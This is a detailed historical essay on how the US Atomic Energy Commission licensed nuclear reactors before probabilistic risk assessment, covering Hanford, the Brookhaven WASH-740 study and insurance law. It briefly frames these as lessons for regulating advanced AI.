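# How the United States licensed nuclear reactors before probabilistic risk assessment, and what this suggests for AI

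## Reactors, the Atomic Energy Commission and the license review

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was the federal agency that licensed the first commercial nuclear power plants in the United States. It began licensing plants in the mid-1950s and continued for almost twenty years without being able to calculate how likely a serious reactor accident was. Its reviewers instead imagined the worst accident they found believable, made pessimistic assumptions about its course, and asked whether the plant's equipment and its distance from towns would still protect the public. The method was developed in the late 1940s for the government's plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington. Regulators still relied on a much altered form of it when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979.

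A regulator of advanced AI has reason to study this episode, because it too must make decisions before anyone can measure the risk. The reactor cases show what one agency did in that position and which of its decisions held up.

### Heat, fission products and barriers

A nuclear power plant boils water to drive a turbine, as a coal plant does. The heat comes from splitting uranium atoms. When a neutron splits an atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms. Operators regulate this chain reaction with control rods, which absorb neutrons. Inserting the rods slows or stops the reaction, and withdrawing them speeds it up. A coolant, usually water, carries the heat out of the core. In a boiling-water reactor, the coolant turns to steam and drives the turbine. In a pressurized-water reactor, the coolant stays liquid and boils a separate supply of water.

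The fragments of the split atoms are called fission products, and most are radioactive. *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors* (McCullough, Mills and Teller, 1955) gave figures for a plant producing 250,000 kilowatts of heat, enough for about 60,000 kilowatts of electricity. In a year it would make about 100 kilograms of fission products. A day after shutdown, their radioactivity would still equal that of about 300 tons of radium. A year's production would fill a layer of air one kilometer deep and a thousand kilometers on each side if diluted to the highest level then thought tolerable for daily exposure. By the late 1960s utilities were ordering plants more than ten times as powerful.

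Fission products also keep the fuel hot. Pushing in the control rods stops the chain reaction, but the fission products go on decaying and give off heat as they do. For a reactor that has run for a long time at power P₀, McCullough and colleagues put the remaining heat t seconds after shutdown at

P(t) = 0.07 × P₀ / t^0.2

so that about 7 percent of full power remains after one second. Their 250,000-kilowatt plant would still produce about 11,000 kilowatts after ten seconds and 1,700 kilowatts after roughly a day. The decline is slow, and nobody can switch this heat off. If the coolant stops flowing or leaks away, the fuel can melt even though the reactor has shut down correctly. The 1955 paper therefore proposed standby cooling, by gravity, by hoses that an emergency crew would connect, or by a second set of pipes with its own power supply.

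A sudden surge in the chain reaction was another danger, because it could run its course in less than a second. The three physicists and engineers thought its mechanical violence would be closer to that of a car crash than a bomb. Their concern was that a surge, a meltdown, or a chemical reaction between hot metal and water might release the fission products.

Three barriers stand between the radioactive material in a reactor and the public. The first is the cladding, the thin metal tubes that enclose the fuel and hold in most of the radioactive material it produces. The second is the coolant system, a closed circuit of steel vessel, pipes and pumps. The third is the containment building, a gas-tight shell around the other two that should hold whatever leaks from them. McCullough and colleagues pressed for containment buildings because the obvious alternative, a remote site, made little commercial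 sense for a power plant, which has to be reasonably near its customers.

### One agency with two jobs

An act of 1946 created the AEC and made atomic energy a government monopoly. Congress opened the field to private companies in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), it did so less because of any shortage of electricity than because it feared losing what one AEC commissioner called a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union. The act's stated purposes include "widespread participation" in peaceful atomic energy, to the greatest extent consistent with national defense and with public health and safety. Congress made the AEC responsible for both helping to create the industry and protecting the public from it, while the agency continued to build nuclear weapons.

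Members of Congress had considered separate agencies for developing and regulating reactors. According to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), they kept one because few people in the country understood reactors, two agencies would have competed for them, and a regulator and a developer working at cross-purposes might have frustrated the whole enterprise. A conflict of interest seemed minor by comparison. In January 1955 the AEC announced its Power Demonstration Reactor Program, which offered companies free research in government laboratories and waived charges for the use of fuel for seven years. According to *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986), the agency was unsure that private firms would take the risk at all.

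The AEC's promotional aim influenced its safety rules. Harold Price, the lawyer who oversaw their drafting, ran a Division of Civilian Application that also helped companies enter the nuclear business. Commissioner Willard Libby feared in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Kenneth Nichols, the AEC's general manager, told the commissioners that they wanted "to get into the licensee's business as little as possible". Promotion also gave the AEC a motive for caution, since everyone in the field knew that one bad accident could finish the industry. Walker and Wellock nevertheless judge that promoting and regulating nuclear power were incompatible duties for a single agency, and say that the AEC gradually lost public trust because it gave priority to weapons and promotion. Congress eventually split the agency, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)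 took over licensing in January 1975.

### The outside experts

The main check on the AEC's enthusiasm was the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS). The AEC formed it in July 1953 by merging a committee set up in 1947 under the physicist Edward Teller with another that studied reactor locations. Its members were part-time consultants. In 1955 they included professors of physics and engineering, chemists from industry, a meteorologist from the Weather Bureau and an executive of the Travelers Insurance Company. The chairman was C. Rogers McCullough, a chemist from Monsanto.

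The committee only advised, and the AEC's five commissioners reserved the right to weigh safety against the rest of the program. The committee's part-time members also could not keep up with the work. The full committee met seven times between the spring of 1954 and April 1955, compared with twenty times in the previous six years. In April 1955 the AEC added a full-time hazards staff, which at first had a reactor engineer, a reactor physicist and two secretaries. Within a year of moving to Price's division, the staff had fourteen professionals. From late summer 1956 to mid-1957 McCullough directed the staff's work while still chairing the ACRS, so he took part in both reviews, which were supposed to be separate. According to Mazuzan and Walker, this bothered some of the committee's members.

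### Permission to build, then permission to run

Congress modeled the licensing procedure on the one it had written for broadcasters in 1934. A company first applied for a construction permit. Once it had finished the plant, it applied for an operating license, which let it load fuel and start the reactor.

The AEC required "reasonable assurance" for a construction permit that the company could build and run the proposed type of plant at the proposed site "without undue risk to the health and safety of the ...". The design did not have to be finished, and the AEC could issue the permit on condition that the company supply missing technical information later. General Manager Kenneth Fields, Nichols's successor, told Congress in 1956 that all the demonstration power reactors would probably need conditional permits for the next few years. Officials knew that building before the safety questions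 were answered was open to dispute. But they saw no other way to get untried designs built quickly, and they assumed they would have the answers before the fuel arrived.

In principle, the second step protected the public if the questions went unanswered. In *Principles and Criteria in Safety Evaluation of Nuclear Facilities*, Beck (1957), head of the AEC's hazards branch, stated the rule that a construction permit did not oblige the agency to approve the completed plant. In an order of about January 1960, the AEC likewise let Atomics International, a division of North American Aviation, build a reactor to its preliminary design, but withheld permission to operate until the company had filed a final hazards report and the agency had found the final design safe enough. The commissioners therefore had the power to reject a completed plant, but that does not establish whether they would have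 used it after the owner had paid for construction.

### The hazards report

At both steps, the AEC judged a document that the applicant wrote. According to Beck, the preliminary hazards report had four parts: the site, including its population, weather, water and earthquakes; the reactor; the building and auxiliary systems; and an analysis of what could go wrong. A dozen pages might be enough for a small, well-proven reactor in a good location.

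The last part made the main case for the plant's safety. Since few details of the design were settled, the applicant could not describe the plant's hazards exactly, so it set an upper limit on them. It identified an accident whose damage no other believable accident at that plant could exceed. It then worked out the consequences for the staff and the neighbors, and showed that the safeguards would still protect the public. It also had to state its assumptions and methods clearly enough for the AEC's staff to redo the calculation. If no believable accident released any fission products, the applicant was to invent and analyze an unbelievable one that did, to show how much protection the site itself provided. The final report repeated the analysis for the plant as built and added the operating organization and emergency plans.

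The public could read the applicant's report, apart from company secrets, but in the mid-1950s the AEC did not release its staff's analysis or the ACRS's advice, and its meetings were closed. Mazuzan and Walker note that the AEC released so little before issuing a permit that opponents could in practice demand a hearing only afterward.

The AEC reviewed each application individually because hardly any two plants were alike. The early proposals included pressurized-water and boiling-water reactors, a reactor cooled with liquid sodium and moderated with graphite, a fast breeder (which makes more fuel than it burns), and a reactor cooled with an organic liquid. A limit that suited one design might be meaningless for another. The reviewers also had to assess each site together with its reactor, since Beck held that a reactor could go almost anywhere if it had enough containment and other safeguards.

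Basic knowledge was missing too. In 1957 McCullough listed some of the gaps: how steel and other metals behaved under stress in a reactor, how radiation changed materials, how water reacted with hot uranium, zirconium and aluminum, and how to clean up a large area after an accident. Engineers learned a little from experiments. At a test station in Idaho, engineers from Argonne National Laboratory deliberately drove a small boiling-water reactor into a power surge that melted part of its core, and confirmed that the resulting steam damped the chain reaction. But as late as October 1960, the ACRS told the AEC's chairman in its letter *Reactor Site Criteria* (1960) that it was premature to put numerical limits on the factors in a site review.

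### A matter of judgment

In 1956 McCullough told the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment", given the technical uncertainties and the short operating experience. Judgment was needed because, as he had written with Mills and Teller a year earlier, reactors had caused essentially no serious accidents, so there were no accident statistics of the kind that insurance companies use to price risk.

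AEC officials often cited their clean safety record, but it was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Such records are measured in reactor-years, where one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. Suppose a country has accumulated 100 reactor-years without a serious accident. If the true rate were three accidents per 100 reactor-years, the chance of having no accidents in that time would still be about one in twenty. The record therefore cannot rule out an accident every 33 reactor-years or so, which would be intolerable for an industry planning dozens of plants near cities.

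### Deterministic and probabilistic analysis

The AEC instead used what is now called deterministic analysis. The analyst assumes a specified accident and pessimistic conditions, then checks whether the plant stays within fixed limits. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *White Paper on Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1999) divides risk into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Deterministic analysis explicitly addresses only the first and third. Whoever chooses which accidents to analyze judges their likelihood without measuring it.

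In the 1950s, the accident at the top of that list was the maximum credible accident, the worst one that reviewers considered believable for a given reactor. The later term is design-basis accident, meaning one that a plant must be designed to withstand. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) gives a major break in the coolant system as an example, and a meteor strike as an event that reviewers considered possible but not credible. Such events are beyond the design basis, and the plant does not need equipment to handle them.

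Conservative margins and defense in depth also made up for the missing likelihoods. A conservative margin is the gap engineers deliberately leave between what an analysis assumes or allows and what they expect to happen. Defense in depth means using several independent layers of protection, so that one failure does not lead to harm. The three barriers are the clearest example. The layers need to be independent because a common-cause failure, in which supposedly separate parts fail for one shared reason, can disable several of them at once.

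In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the analyst answers all three of the NRC's questions by listing the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimating the probability and consequences of each. Nobody did this systematically for American power reactors until 1975.

A tank of water with a heater and two relief valves can show the difference. The numbers here are invented. The tank normally works at a pressure of 10 bar, would burst at about 30, and must by rule stay below 20. Either valve alone should be able to let out enough steam.

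A deterministic analyst postulates that the heater jams at full power, that nobody notices, and that one valve sticks shut. The analyst also assumes, pessimistically, that the heater is 10 percent stronger and the working valve passes 10 percent less steam than rated. The pressure peaks at 17 bar, 3 bar below the limit, so the tank passes. The tank would burst 10 bar above the limit, and the pessimistic assumptions add further margin. The analyst leaves out the case in which both valves stick, having judged it too unlikely to postulate.

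A PRA analyst starts with how often the heater jams, say once in ten years. Each valve fails to open once in a hundred attempts. If the valves fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 attempts, and the tank bursts about once in 100,000 years. But the two valves came from the same factory, and the analyst estimates that a shared defect disables both once in 1,000 attempts, which would burst the tank about once in 10,000 years. If a burst injures two people on average, the two kinds of valve failure together cause about 0.0002 injuries a year, and the shared defect accounts for nine-tenths of that risk. Buying the second valve from a different maker would therefore reduce the risk more than thickening the steel, and the analyst could not have learned this from the 17-bar result.

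The PRA result is only as accurate as the figures that go into it. If the shared defect is ten times as common as the analyst assumed, the answer is wrong by nearly a factor of ten. A sequence nobody thought of, such as a closed shutoff cock beneath both valves, is in effect given a probability of zero. The deterministic test needs no failure rates, and in 1956 nobody had trustworthy ones for reactors.

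## Hanford and the distance formula, 1947 to 1953

The AEC formed its first panel of outside experts, the Reactor Safeguards Committee, in June 1947 to review reactors its laboratories wanted to build. Argonne National Laboratory was deciding whether to build a test facility in Chicago or the Idaho desert, and Brookhaven National Laboratory planned a reactor on Long Island. Edward Teller chaired the committee for six years, and his friends, anxious for progress, called it the Committee for Reactor Prevention.

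### Trials on paper

Most industries had learned safety from their failures, but Teller thought reactor failures would be too dangerous for builders to do the same. In a passage that Mazuzan and Walker quote, he wrote that a manufacturing error in a car might kill up to ten people, and an error in planning an airplane's safety devices might kill 150. A reactor that released its radioactive contents in the wrong place could endanger a whole city. The trials therefore "had to be on paper".

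The committee asked the designers of each reactor to imagine the worst possible accident and to design equipment that would make it impossible. The members then tried to think of something worse, and if they found a plausible mishap beyond those the designers had discussed, they judged the hazard analysis inadequate. In most cases, Teller wrote, the exercise made people cautious enough for the committee to advise the AEC that the reactor would be sufficiently safe.

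The first engineer on the committee objected that safeguards should rest on experience rather than theory, and that reactors were too new for anyone to establish safeguards yet. He resigned after the first meeting, citing other duties. He had a point, because Teller's procedure could uncover only accidents that a designer or reviewer thought of. But taken strictly, his objection would have ruled out building any reactors, which would have kept anyone from gaining the experience he wanted.

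By 1951 the AEC had formalized the procedure by requiring a hazards summary report, an early form of the report that power companies later filed. The committee met to discuss a report only if it raised a major issue or concerned a new type of reactor.

North Carolina State College went through this review for a small research reactor on its campus, the world's first civilian reactor. The committee asked about runaways (surges in the chain reaction), fire, earthquakes, sabotage and routine leaks. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom*, the college chose a type of reactor whose chain reaction weakened strongly as it heated up, which made a runaway unlikely. It also added interlocks and very dense concrete shielding to protect against saboteurs. The college had to deal with the most important safety questions before beginning construction.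 The AEC then withheld the enriched uranium fuel until the college had answered the remaining questions and the reactor had passed a final inspection. The reactor started up in September 1953. By then the "plausible mishap" was becoming the maximum credible accident. The standard had also loosened slightly, since a designer could now show that the reactor would either prevent the accident or limit its effects.

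### A circle around each reactor

The committee also wanted distance between reactors and people. It used a formula, which Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, gives as

R = 0.01 × √P

where P is the reactor's thermal power in kilowatts and R is the radius, in miles, of the area where nobody should live. Hanford's B reactor produced 250 megawatts of heat, or 250,000 kilowatts. The square root of 250,000 is 500, and one-hundredth of that is 5 miles. For a later power reactor of 3,000 megawatts, the square root of 3,000,000 is about 1,732, so the radius would be about 17 miles.

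The radius grows with the square root of the power, so doubling the power doubles the area of the circle. That area is πR², or about 0.000314 × P square miles. The 5-mile circle covers about 79 square miles, and the 17-mile circle covers more than 940.

Hanford itself was smaller than that, eventually covering 670 square miles, according to the National Park Service (2024). The government had chosen the site partly for its isolation and had evicted about 2,000 people to clear it. If the reservation had been a circle with one reactor at its center, the formula would have required all of the land for a reactor of about 2,100 megawatts. The real site had an irregular boundary and several reactors near the Columbia River, and a map in Bartel's history shows their circles extending beyond the boundary. The formula soon became unworkable there, even though Hanford was one of the AEC's most isolated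 sites.

One AEC veteran later called the formula "very conservative and, for reactors now operating, very unrealistic". The committee defended it by writing that "in our present state of knowledge" it could not possibly recommend that people settle any closer. That lack of knowledge was a good reason for a wide margin, but not for choosing 5 miles over 3 or 10. The formula also considered only a reactor's power, so a company that built a gas-tight shell around its reactor, or chose a design that resisted runaways, would have had to buy just as much land as one that did neither. The siting rule that replaced this approach in 1962 started from the radiation dose a neighbor might receive, which allowed reviewers to give credit for such measures.

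### The stalemate over Hanford

The committee considered the Hanford reactors the least safe that the AEC owned. Each was a large block of graphite pierced by tubes that held uranium fuel. Water flowing through the tubes carried away heat but also absorbed neutrons, so if a reactor lost its water, the chain reaction could speed up just as the cooling failed.

A runaway could outpace any operator. In their 1955 paper, McCullough and colleagues estimated its speed with the formula

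T = l / k

where T is the time in which the power grows by a factor of about 2.7, l is the average time between one generation of neutrons and the next, and k is the excess reactivity. Here k measures how far the reactor has gone past the point at which the chain reaction can grow without waiting for the delayed neutrons that some fission products emit. In large reactors of Hanford's general type, l is about a thousandth of a second. If k is 0.01, T is a tenth of a second. Seven such intervals multiply the power by about a thousand, and they take 0.7 seconds. Heating the graphite can slow the reaction in many reactors, but heat needs nearly a minute to spread through four inches of it.

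When the formula failed at Hanford, the committee pressed General Electric, the contractor that ran the reactors, to find "foolproof" safety devices, but the company never found any. The committee kept demanding some assurance of safety, but the reactors kept running because the government needed plutonium for weapons. The AEC had been able to withhold fuel from North Carolina State until it was satisfied, but at Hanford it was the customer as well as the overseer, and a shutdown would have cut off its own supply of plutonium.

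Teller's committee had been asking for a foolproof device, and one candidate was the reactor "fuse", a sealed, automatic unit inside the reactor. It would sense a surge in power and stop the chain reaction within about a second, and nobody would be able to misadjust it or tamper with it. A few years later, McCullough, Mills and Teller conceded in a paper that no foolproof system existed, since "any system can be defeated by a great enough fool", but they expected a successful fuse soon.

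By May 1955, General Electric and the ACRS, the successor to Teller's committee, had still settled little. The ACRS had met with the company the previous December and sent it nine recommendations, one of which was to study loading an entire Hanford reactor with fuses. In its May letter, *Recommendations by Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (1955), General Electric replied that it could not fully judge the idea until three test fuses had been proven in a reactor, which might take until June 1956. Its preliminary study would include the cost and the lost production.

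The margin between the strength of the safety systems and the possible increase in reactivity also looked small to the ACRS. General Electric responded with estimates in inhours, a unit of reactivity. It said that losing all the water, together with any other excess reactivity present at the time, should never add more than 1,000 inhours, and that the safety rods at most of the reactors could subtract 1,500 or more. At the two newest reactors, losing the water would add about 600 inhours, and the fast-acting controls could subtract more than 1,000. The backup system, which dropped neutron-absorbing balls into the reactor, had a smaller margin. It could subtract about 1,800 inhours, and holding the reactor shut down over a longer period might require 1,350 to 1,600. The company called these margins appreciable, but said they did not cover the melting of large amounts of enriched fuel, which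 could add far more reactivity. It was still studying fuel that would reduce or remove that danger.

General Electric rejected outright the ACRS's suggestion of a permanent reactor safety committee at Hanford. The company replied that it had tried committees before and preferred to make named managers responsible for safety. This preference had some merit, since a committee can make it unclear who must act. But the same managers were responsible for producing plutonium, and under this arrangement nobody at the site had the separate job of raising safety objections.

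The AEC eventually eased the dispute by starting a program to make the reactor buildings more airtight and fit them with filters to catch escaping radioactive material. In *The Wahluke Slope* (1958), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards advised the AEC to let farmers settle an outer zone of the land across the river from the reactors at once, before the work was finished, because it expected few settlers in the first years. It wanted to keep the inner zone empty permanently, even though distance offered "no certain protection". The committee still believed that the Hanford reactors posed greater potential risks than many others, including the large power reactors then under construction. It attributed these risks to the reactors' early design and their role in national security.

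### General Electric tries to calculate the odds

An estimate of the probability of an accident might have settled the argument much earlier. The committee observed in 1950 that other technologies routinely used probabilities to assess risk. Wellock (2021) reports in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that the committee said its concerns would disappear if someone could show that the probability of a reactor disaster was only one in a million. General Electric was confident that its estimates of an accident's consequences were conservative, but it had no comparable estimate of the likelihood.

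In 1953 the company's director of statistics at Hanford proposed a way to get one, in a memorandum titled "The Evaluation of Probability of Disaster". The director reasoned that a disaster would come at the end of a "chain of events", a series of small malfunctions and mistakes. Analysts could study each event separately and then combine the results. For a chain of three events, the rule is

P(disaster) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

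Suppose, with invented numbers, that a main water pipe breaks once in 100 reactor-years, that the safety rods then fail to drop once in 100 times, and that the backup balls also fail once in 100 times. All three failures would then occur together once in a million reactor-years. A company would need about three million reactor-years without a disaster to demonstrate that rate directly with 95 percent confidence. It would need only about 300 successful drops to show that the rods fail no more than once in 100 drops. The memorandum's approach offered a way to learn about a disaster too rare to observe by testing for the more common failures that would lead to it.

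The rods and the balls at Hanford fell into the same channels, so one fault could stop both. In 1954 the ACRS worried that the balls might jam there because the clearances were small. General Electric replied that it had run many full-scale drop tests without seeing the balls jam. But the last factor in the calculation depends on how often the balls fail when a pipe has just burst and the rods have already stuck. If whatever bent a channel and stopped the rods would almost certainly stop the balls too, that factor is close to 1, and the disaster in the example happens once in 10,000 reactor-years.

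After eight months, General Electric concluded that it could not get realistic probabilities. The most serious problem was that its staff had trouble imagining all the ways a reactor could fail. However carefully they analyzed the chains of events they had listed, their estimates would leave out any they had missed.

A second obstacle was that the company's data on failures were not in a form that suited the statistical method. For example, a repair log may show how often a valve broke but not how often it worked, and a failure rate requires both. General Electric wrote in its 1955 letter that it was still compiling a history of equipment failures, operating errors and emergency shutdowns at Hanford. The ACRS had asked for this history in the hope of spotting future problems. Wellock adds that the company had too little operating experience and too little computing power.

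Another problem was that the statisticians did not know the reactors and the engineers did not know statistics, so neither group could easily catch the other's mistakes. An engineer might see that two failures shared a cause without knowing that this ruled out simply multiplying their probabilities. A statistician would know that rule but might not know that the rods and balls used the same channels. In the 1960s, engineers borrowed fault trees from the missile program, which gave them diagrams of combined failures that both professions could read.

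General Electric kept estimating how often individual components and systems failed after 1953, hoping to combine the results into a model of a whole reactor. In 1964 its staff admitted that the effort had failed.

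## The 1957 Brookhaven study and the missing probability

Congress needed the same missing probability in the mid-1950s, when it tried to arrange accident insurance for private reactors. Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic products division, had warned in 1954 that an accident could cost more than any contractor or insurance company had. Insurers formed pools and offered about $60 million of cover per plant. They had never offered another American industry more than $15 million, but the reactor companies still thought $60 million was too little. McCune later told Congress that without government protection his company would stop work on the Dresden plant in Illinois.

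### Insurance for an accident nobody could price

Senator Clinton Anderson, a former insurance executive, and Representative Melvin Price sponsored the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The act committed the government to pay up to $500 million in damages beyond what private insurers covered. James Ramey, staff director of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, had suggested the figure because it was halfway between zero and a billion dollars. The AEC wanted no ceiling because nobody could estimate the size of the risk, but Anderson doubted that Congress would approve an unlimited commitment.

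AEC officials had first tried to estimate the damage themselves. In June 1956 they told the committee that a plant producing 200,000 kilowatts of electricity might cause up to $900 million in property damage if it released all its fission products. Anderson asked for a fuller study the next month, and the AEC gave the work to Brookhaven National Laboratory. The AEC's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* was finished in March 1957 and is usually called WASH-740, after its document number.

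### What Brookhaven assumed

Kenneth Downes, a Brookhaven engineer, led the study. His group imagined a reactor about thirty miles from a major city, producing 500,000 kilowatts of heat, enough to generate 100,000 to 200,000 kilowatts of electricity. They assumed it had run for 180 days, long enough to build up nearly its full stock of fission products. The group calculated the harm from three sizes of release, varying the weather and the size of the radioactive particles.

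If the core released all its fission products but the containment building held them, the group expected no injuries in the best conditions. The public's losses would come from evacuation and unusable land. If the gases, the iodine and 1 percent of the strontium escaped from the building, between 2 and 900 people might die. If half the fission products escaped, the estimates ranged from zero to 3,400 deaths, zero to 43,000 injuries, and $500,000 to $7 billion in property damage.

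The famous figures of 3,400 deaths and $7 billion therefore describe a very large release in bad weather. In better weather the same release might kill nobody. But the group said that some combinations of conditions could do more damage than its worst case. Its $7 billion figure was nearly eight times the AEC's highest estimate from the previous year, which assumed a plant of about the same size and a smaller release. Estimates of consequences were evidently unsettled too, even though reactor experts trusted them more than estimates of probability.

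This worst case was much more severe than the maximum credible accidents that the AEC used in licensing. Brookhaven assumed the containment building, usually the last safeguard, had also failed. A plant capable of the accident in WASH-740 could still pass its license review, because the reviewers had judged that accident too unlikely to consider.

### The expert poll

That judgment required a probability, and Brookhaven could not find a sound one. Reactors had not run long enough to supply statistics. Combining the chances of separate failures would not work either, because nobody knew, for example, how years of radiation would affect reactor materials. Brookhaven therefore asked experts for their opinions.

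Some experts refused to give a number. Mazuzan and Walker write that several believed nobody could calculate such a probability, and others feared that a figure would suggest they knew more than they did. According to Bartel, some would not answer because any number would encourage the belief that the probability could be determined.

Those who did answer put each reactor's yearly chance of serious core damage, with nothing escaping from the reactor vessel, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. They put the chance of a release that the containment would hold between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and the chance of a major release outside the containment between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The study warned that these numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact".

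Although its accident probabilities were guesses, the Brookhaven study used them to estimate the risk to the public. It took the most pessimistic figure for a major outside release, 1 in 100,000 a year for each reactor, and assumed that the country had 100 reactors, which implied one such accident every thousand years on average. If each accident killed 3,000 people, the average would be three deaths a year. In a population of about 170 million, the yearly risk to any one person would be roughly 1 in 57 million. The study gave it as 1 in 50 million and compared it with a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying in a car accident. The car figure was based on thousands of actual deaths a year, while the reactor figure depended on a guessed probability and on assumptions about the number of reactors and the deaths per accident.

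The study called the probability of a catastrophe "exceedingly low" and added that nobody knew, or would ever know, exactly how low. The study had little effect on the bill, which passed easily. Representative Chet Holifield of California, the only member of the Joint Committee to dissent, cited the study's worst case of $7 billion to argue that the government was taking on a liability of unknown size. Private and public coverage together came to $560 million, about 8 percent of that figure, and victims of a larger accident would have to ask Congress for the rest. The act also made the ACRS a statutory body, opened its reports to the public and required a hearing on every reactor application.

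### The update of 1964 and 1965

The AEC's authority to cover newly licensed plants was due to expire in August 1967. The coal industry opposed the subsidy, and its allies in Congress asked why taxpayers had to insure reactors that the AEC called safe. According to *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), Holifield casually asked at a 1964 hearing whether the AEC would update the Brookhaven study before seeking an extension. Ramey, by then an AEC commissioner, agreed.

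Brookhaven's new study produced a worse result than the 1957 study. Frank Pittman, who headed the AEC's reactor research, had warned the Joint Committee that this might happen if the same methods were applied to larger reactors, though some officials hoped that newer safety equipment would produce a milder result. Downes, again in charge at Brookhaven, modeled a plant producing 1,000,000 kilowatts of electricity, at least five times the size of the 1957 plant. He assumed that the core melted, the emergency equipment failed and a large hole opened in the containment. One estimate reached 45,000 deaths. Brookhaven later put the damage at $17 billion and the area with significant contamination at 10,000 to 100,000 square kilometers.

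Clifford Beck, now the AEC's deputy director of regulation, chaired a committee of officials that guided the work. Its members objected that Brookhaven did not account for modern safeguards. Downes replied that his task was to find the worst accident that nobody could prove impossible, and that the safeguards were unproven or might fail. The officials could not overrule him easily, because if they assumed that the containment would work, the calculated harm outside the plant would almost disappear, and so would the argument for extending Price-Anderson. But assuming that it would fail would give opponents of nuclear power a figure of tens of thousands of deaths.

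Beck hoped that knowing the probability of a catastrophe would put its consequences in proportion. He hired the Planning Research Corporation, which was developing ways to estimate probabilities for other AEC projects. Its analysts had records of about 1,500 reactor-years from various types of American reactor. They reported 95 percent confidence that the chance of a catastrophe was no more than 1 in 500 per reactor-year. They believed the true figure was lower but had too little data to show it. If the rate were that high, they wrote, there would be "serious reservations about the safety of nuclear reactors". Wellock points out that a fleet of 1,000 reactors could then have two major accidents a year.

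A "quasi-quantitative" estimate, which combined expert judgment, failure data and diagrams of the plant's systems, put the accident rate between 10^-8 and 10^-16 per reactor-year. Wellock names no author for it, but Bartel credits it to Planning Research, and Walker traces a set of very low "quasi-probabilities" to the same firm. The range runs from one accident per reactor in 100 million years to one in ten quadrillion years, which is about 700,000 times the age of the universe. The AEC's regulatory staff judged the estimates useless.

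Multiplying the failure rates of supposedly independent systems easily produces very small probabilities. If four safeguards each failed once in 10,000 attempts, and their failures were independent, all four would fail together once in 10^16 attempts. Bartel reports that the AEC traced much of the error in its estimates to common-cause failures, which this multiplication ignores.

### How many years it takes to check a number

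The figure of 1 in 500 follows from a short calculation. If the true accident rate is r per reactor-year, the chance of seeing no accidents in n reactor-years is

P(no accidents) = (1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−rn)

To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, a statistician sets this chance at 5 percent. Then rn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

r ≤ 3/n, with 95 percent confidence

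With 1,500 reactor-years, 3/n is 1 in 500. Turning the formula around gives the accident-free experience needed to confirm a stated rate.

| Rate to confirm, per reactor-year | Accident-free reactor-years needed | Time needed with 100 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 1,500 | 15 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3,000 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 30,000 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 3 million years |

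A single accident during that time would raise the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The calculation also gives every reactor-year equal weight. In 1965 that meant counting the years of small, early reactors as evidence about unbuilt plants many times more powerful.

A clean record also does little to distinguish a good reactor from an excellent one. If the true accident rate were 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the chance of 1,500 reactor-years without an accident would be 86 percent. If the rate were 1 in a billion, the chance would be almost 100 percent. These chances are so close that someone undecided between the two rates would have learned very little from the industry's whole history.

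### Whether a number was worse than none

The regulators objected to numerical estimates largely because of this arithmetic. A company could claim a rate of one in a million, and nobody then alive would see the claim tested. The estimate would also omit any failure that the analysts had not imagined, as General Electric had found at Hanford. Analysts could also get a low number by choosing convenient assumptions. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser to the AEC and later the NRC, wrote in a 1975 memorandum that "You can make probabilistic numbers prove anything", meaning that they proved nothing (quoted in Lochbaum 2017, *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*). On this view, a precise figure does more harm than a verbal description, because people will use it in further calculations, compare it with the risk of car accidents and forget where it came from.

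But "exceedingly low" was a probability claim too, and nobody had tested it. The AEC relied on it whenever it licensed a plant that could, in principle, have the kind of accident the Brookhaven study described. The experts also disagreed far more than the phrase suggested. With 1,000 reactors running, their estimates implied anywhere from one major outside release every hundred years to one every million years. Either rate might be called exceedingly low, but a government would plan very differently for each.

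The AEC was considering reactors inside cities while asking Congress to keep insuring them. In March 1965, commissioner John Palfrey told the other commissioners that the agency was in effect saying the risk was "small enough to impose on large populations" but too large for the companies to carry. After eight years without a catastrophe, private insurers raised their cover by only $14 million, explaining that their reserves could not support more.

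The regulators were right to reject 10^-8 to 10^-16 as a basis for licensing. Their objections do not apply to the figure of 1 in 500, which was meant to show how much the operating record could support, not to give the true rate. Anyone with the same records could have checked it. Publishing it would have shown that the case for licensing rested mainly on engineering judgment about the safeguards and very little on experience. Downes drew a similar lesson from the consequences alone. When an industry reviewer asked him whether the results meant the country should stop building reactors, he said no, they meant that "complete reliance must be placed on engineered safeguards".

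### The price of withholding the update

Beck first proposed publishing a short summary without damage figures, then a technical report some months later. A committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade association, saw the drafts and urged the AEC to send Congress only a brief statement. Palfrey argued for publication but gave way. On June 18, 1965, AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter. He conceded that the consequences of an accident could be "substantially more" than those in the 1957 study, without saying how much more, and asserted that the likelihood of a major accident was "still more remote". The AEC had no measurement to support this, and Seaborg left out the 1 in 500. Congress extended the insurance law later that year.

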